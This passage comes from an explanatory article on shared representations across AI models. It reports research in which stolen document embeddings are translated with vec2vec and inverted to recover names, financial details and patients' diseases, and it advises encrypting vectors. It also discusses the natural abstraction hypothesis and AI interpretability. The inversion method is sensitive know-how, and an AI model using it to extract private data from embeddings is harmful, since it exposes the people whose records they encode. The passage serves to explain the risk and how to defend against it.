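Companies often store documents as vectors so they can search them by meaning. Jha and colleagues showed that someone who steals only these vectors can extract information from them by using vec2vec to translate the vectors into a known model's space, then applying tools made for that model. This would be difficult if each model's representations were unique.

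Researchers translated the vectors of 50 emails from the energy company Enron and used an existing method to reconstruct text from them. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of the emails, according to GPT-4o's assessment. The reconstructions included names, dates and financial details but were not exact copies of the emails.

The researchers tried to identify diseases in patient records by making ten guesses for each record from a list of 2,673 descriptions. At least one guess was right for 9% to 36% of the records when the vectors were translated between models with different origins, and for 76% to 100% when the vectors came directly from a known model. Translation therefore lost much of the information but still revealed some patients' diseases.

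If shared documents make this translation possible, a company could protect itself somewhat by training its own embedding model on private text. If the other explanations are correct, this is less likely to help, because the private model would still learn from similar descriptions of the same world, probably with a similar design. Since the cause is uncertain, it is safer to encrypt the vectors and restrict access to them as strictly as to the documents.

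### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some researchers hope that similar representations will make advanced AI systems easier to understand and control. One reason for this hope is the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Under this hypothesis, a small number of variables summarise most of what is useful for predicting the physical world, many kinds of capable learner will find roughly the same variables, and these correspond to concepts people already use.

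Wentworth's mathematical version defines a natural latent as a variable that meets two conditions. Once you know the variable, each part of a system gives you almost no further information about the others, and you can work out the variable from any single part. The species of a pack of animals roughly fits. Seeing one animal's teeth helps you predict another's, but hardly at all if you already know they are wolves, and you can identify the species from any one animal.

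If the hypothesis is right, engineers might find an AI system's concept of harm, check that it matches the human one, and use it to specify what the system should avoid. Current similarities between models are weaker support for this if they come mainly from shared documents. In that case, they show only that models trained on the same pages learn the same concepts, and a system trained on other material might learn different ones.

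The shared-description explanation is more encouraging for systems that learn from people. If it is right, they would acquire human concepts because people wrote the text and chose the pictures, whether or not those concepts are natural in Wentworth's sense. That could be enough for today's language models, but it gives no reason to expect human concepts in a system that learned mostly from simulations or its own trial and error. The shared-design explanation would likewise give no reason to expect them in a system with a new architecture.

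Only the shared-world explanation supports the hypothesis, and the best evidence for it so far concerns physical things. Models of atoms group fluorine with chlorine without learning from web text, but no comparable experiment has tested concepts such as harm or honesty, which depend on what people care about. A system could represent harm exactly as people do and still cause it, because having a concept doesn't determine what the system tries to achieve.
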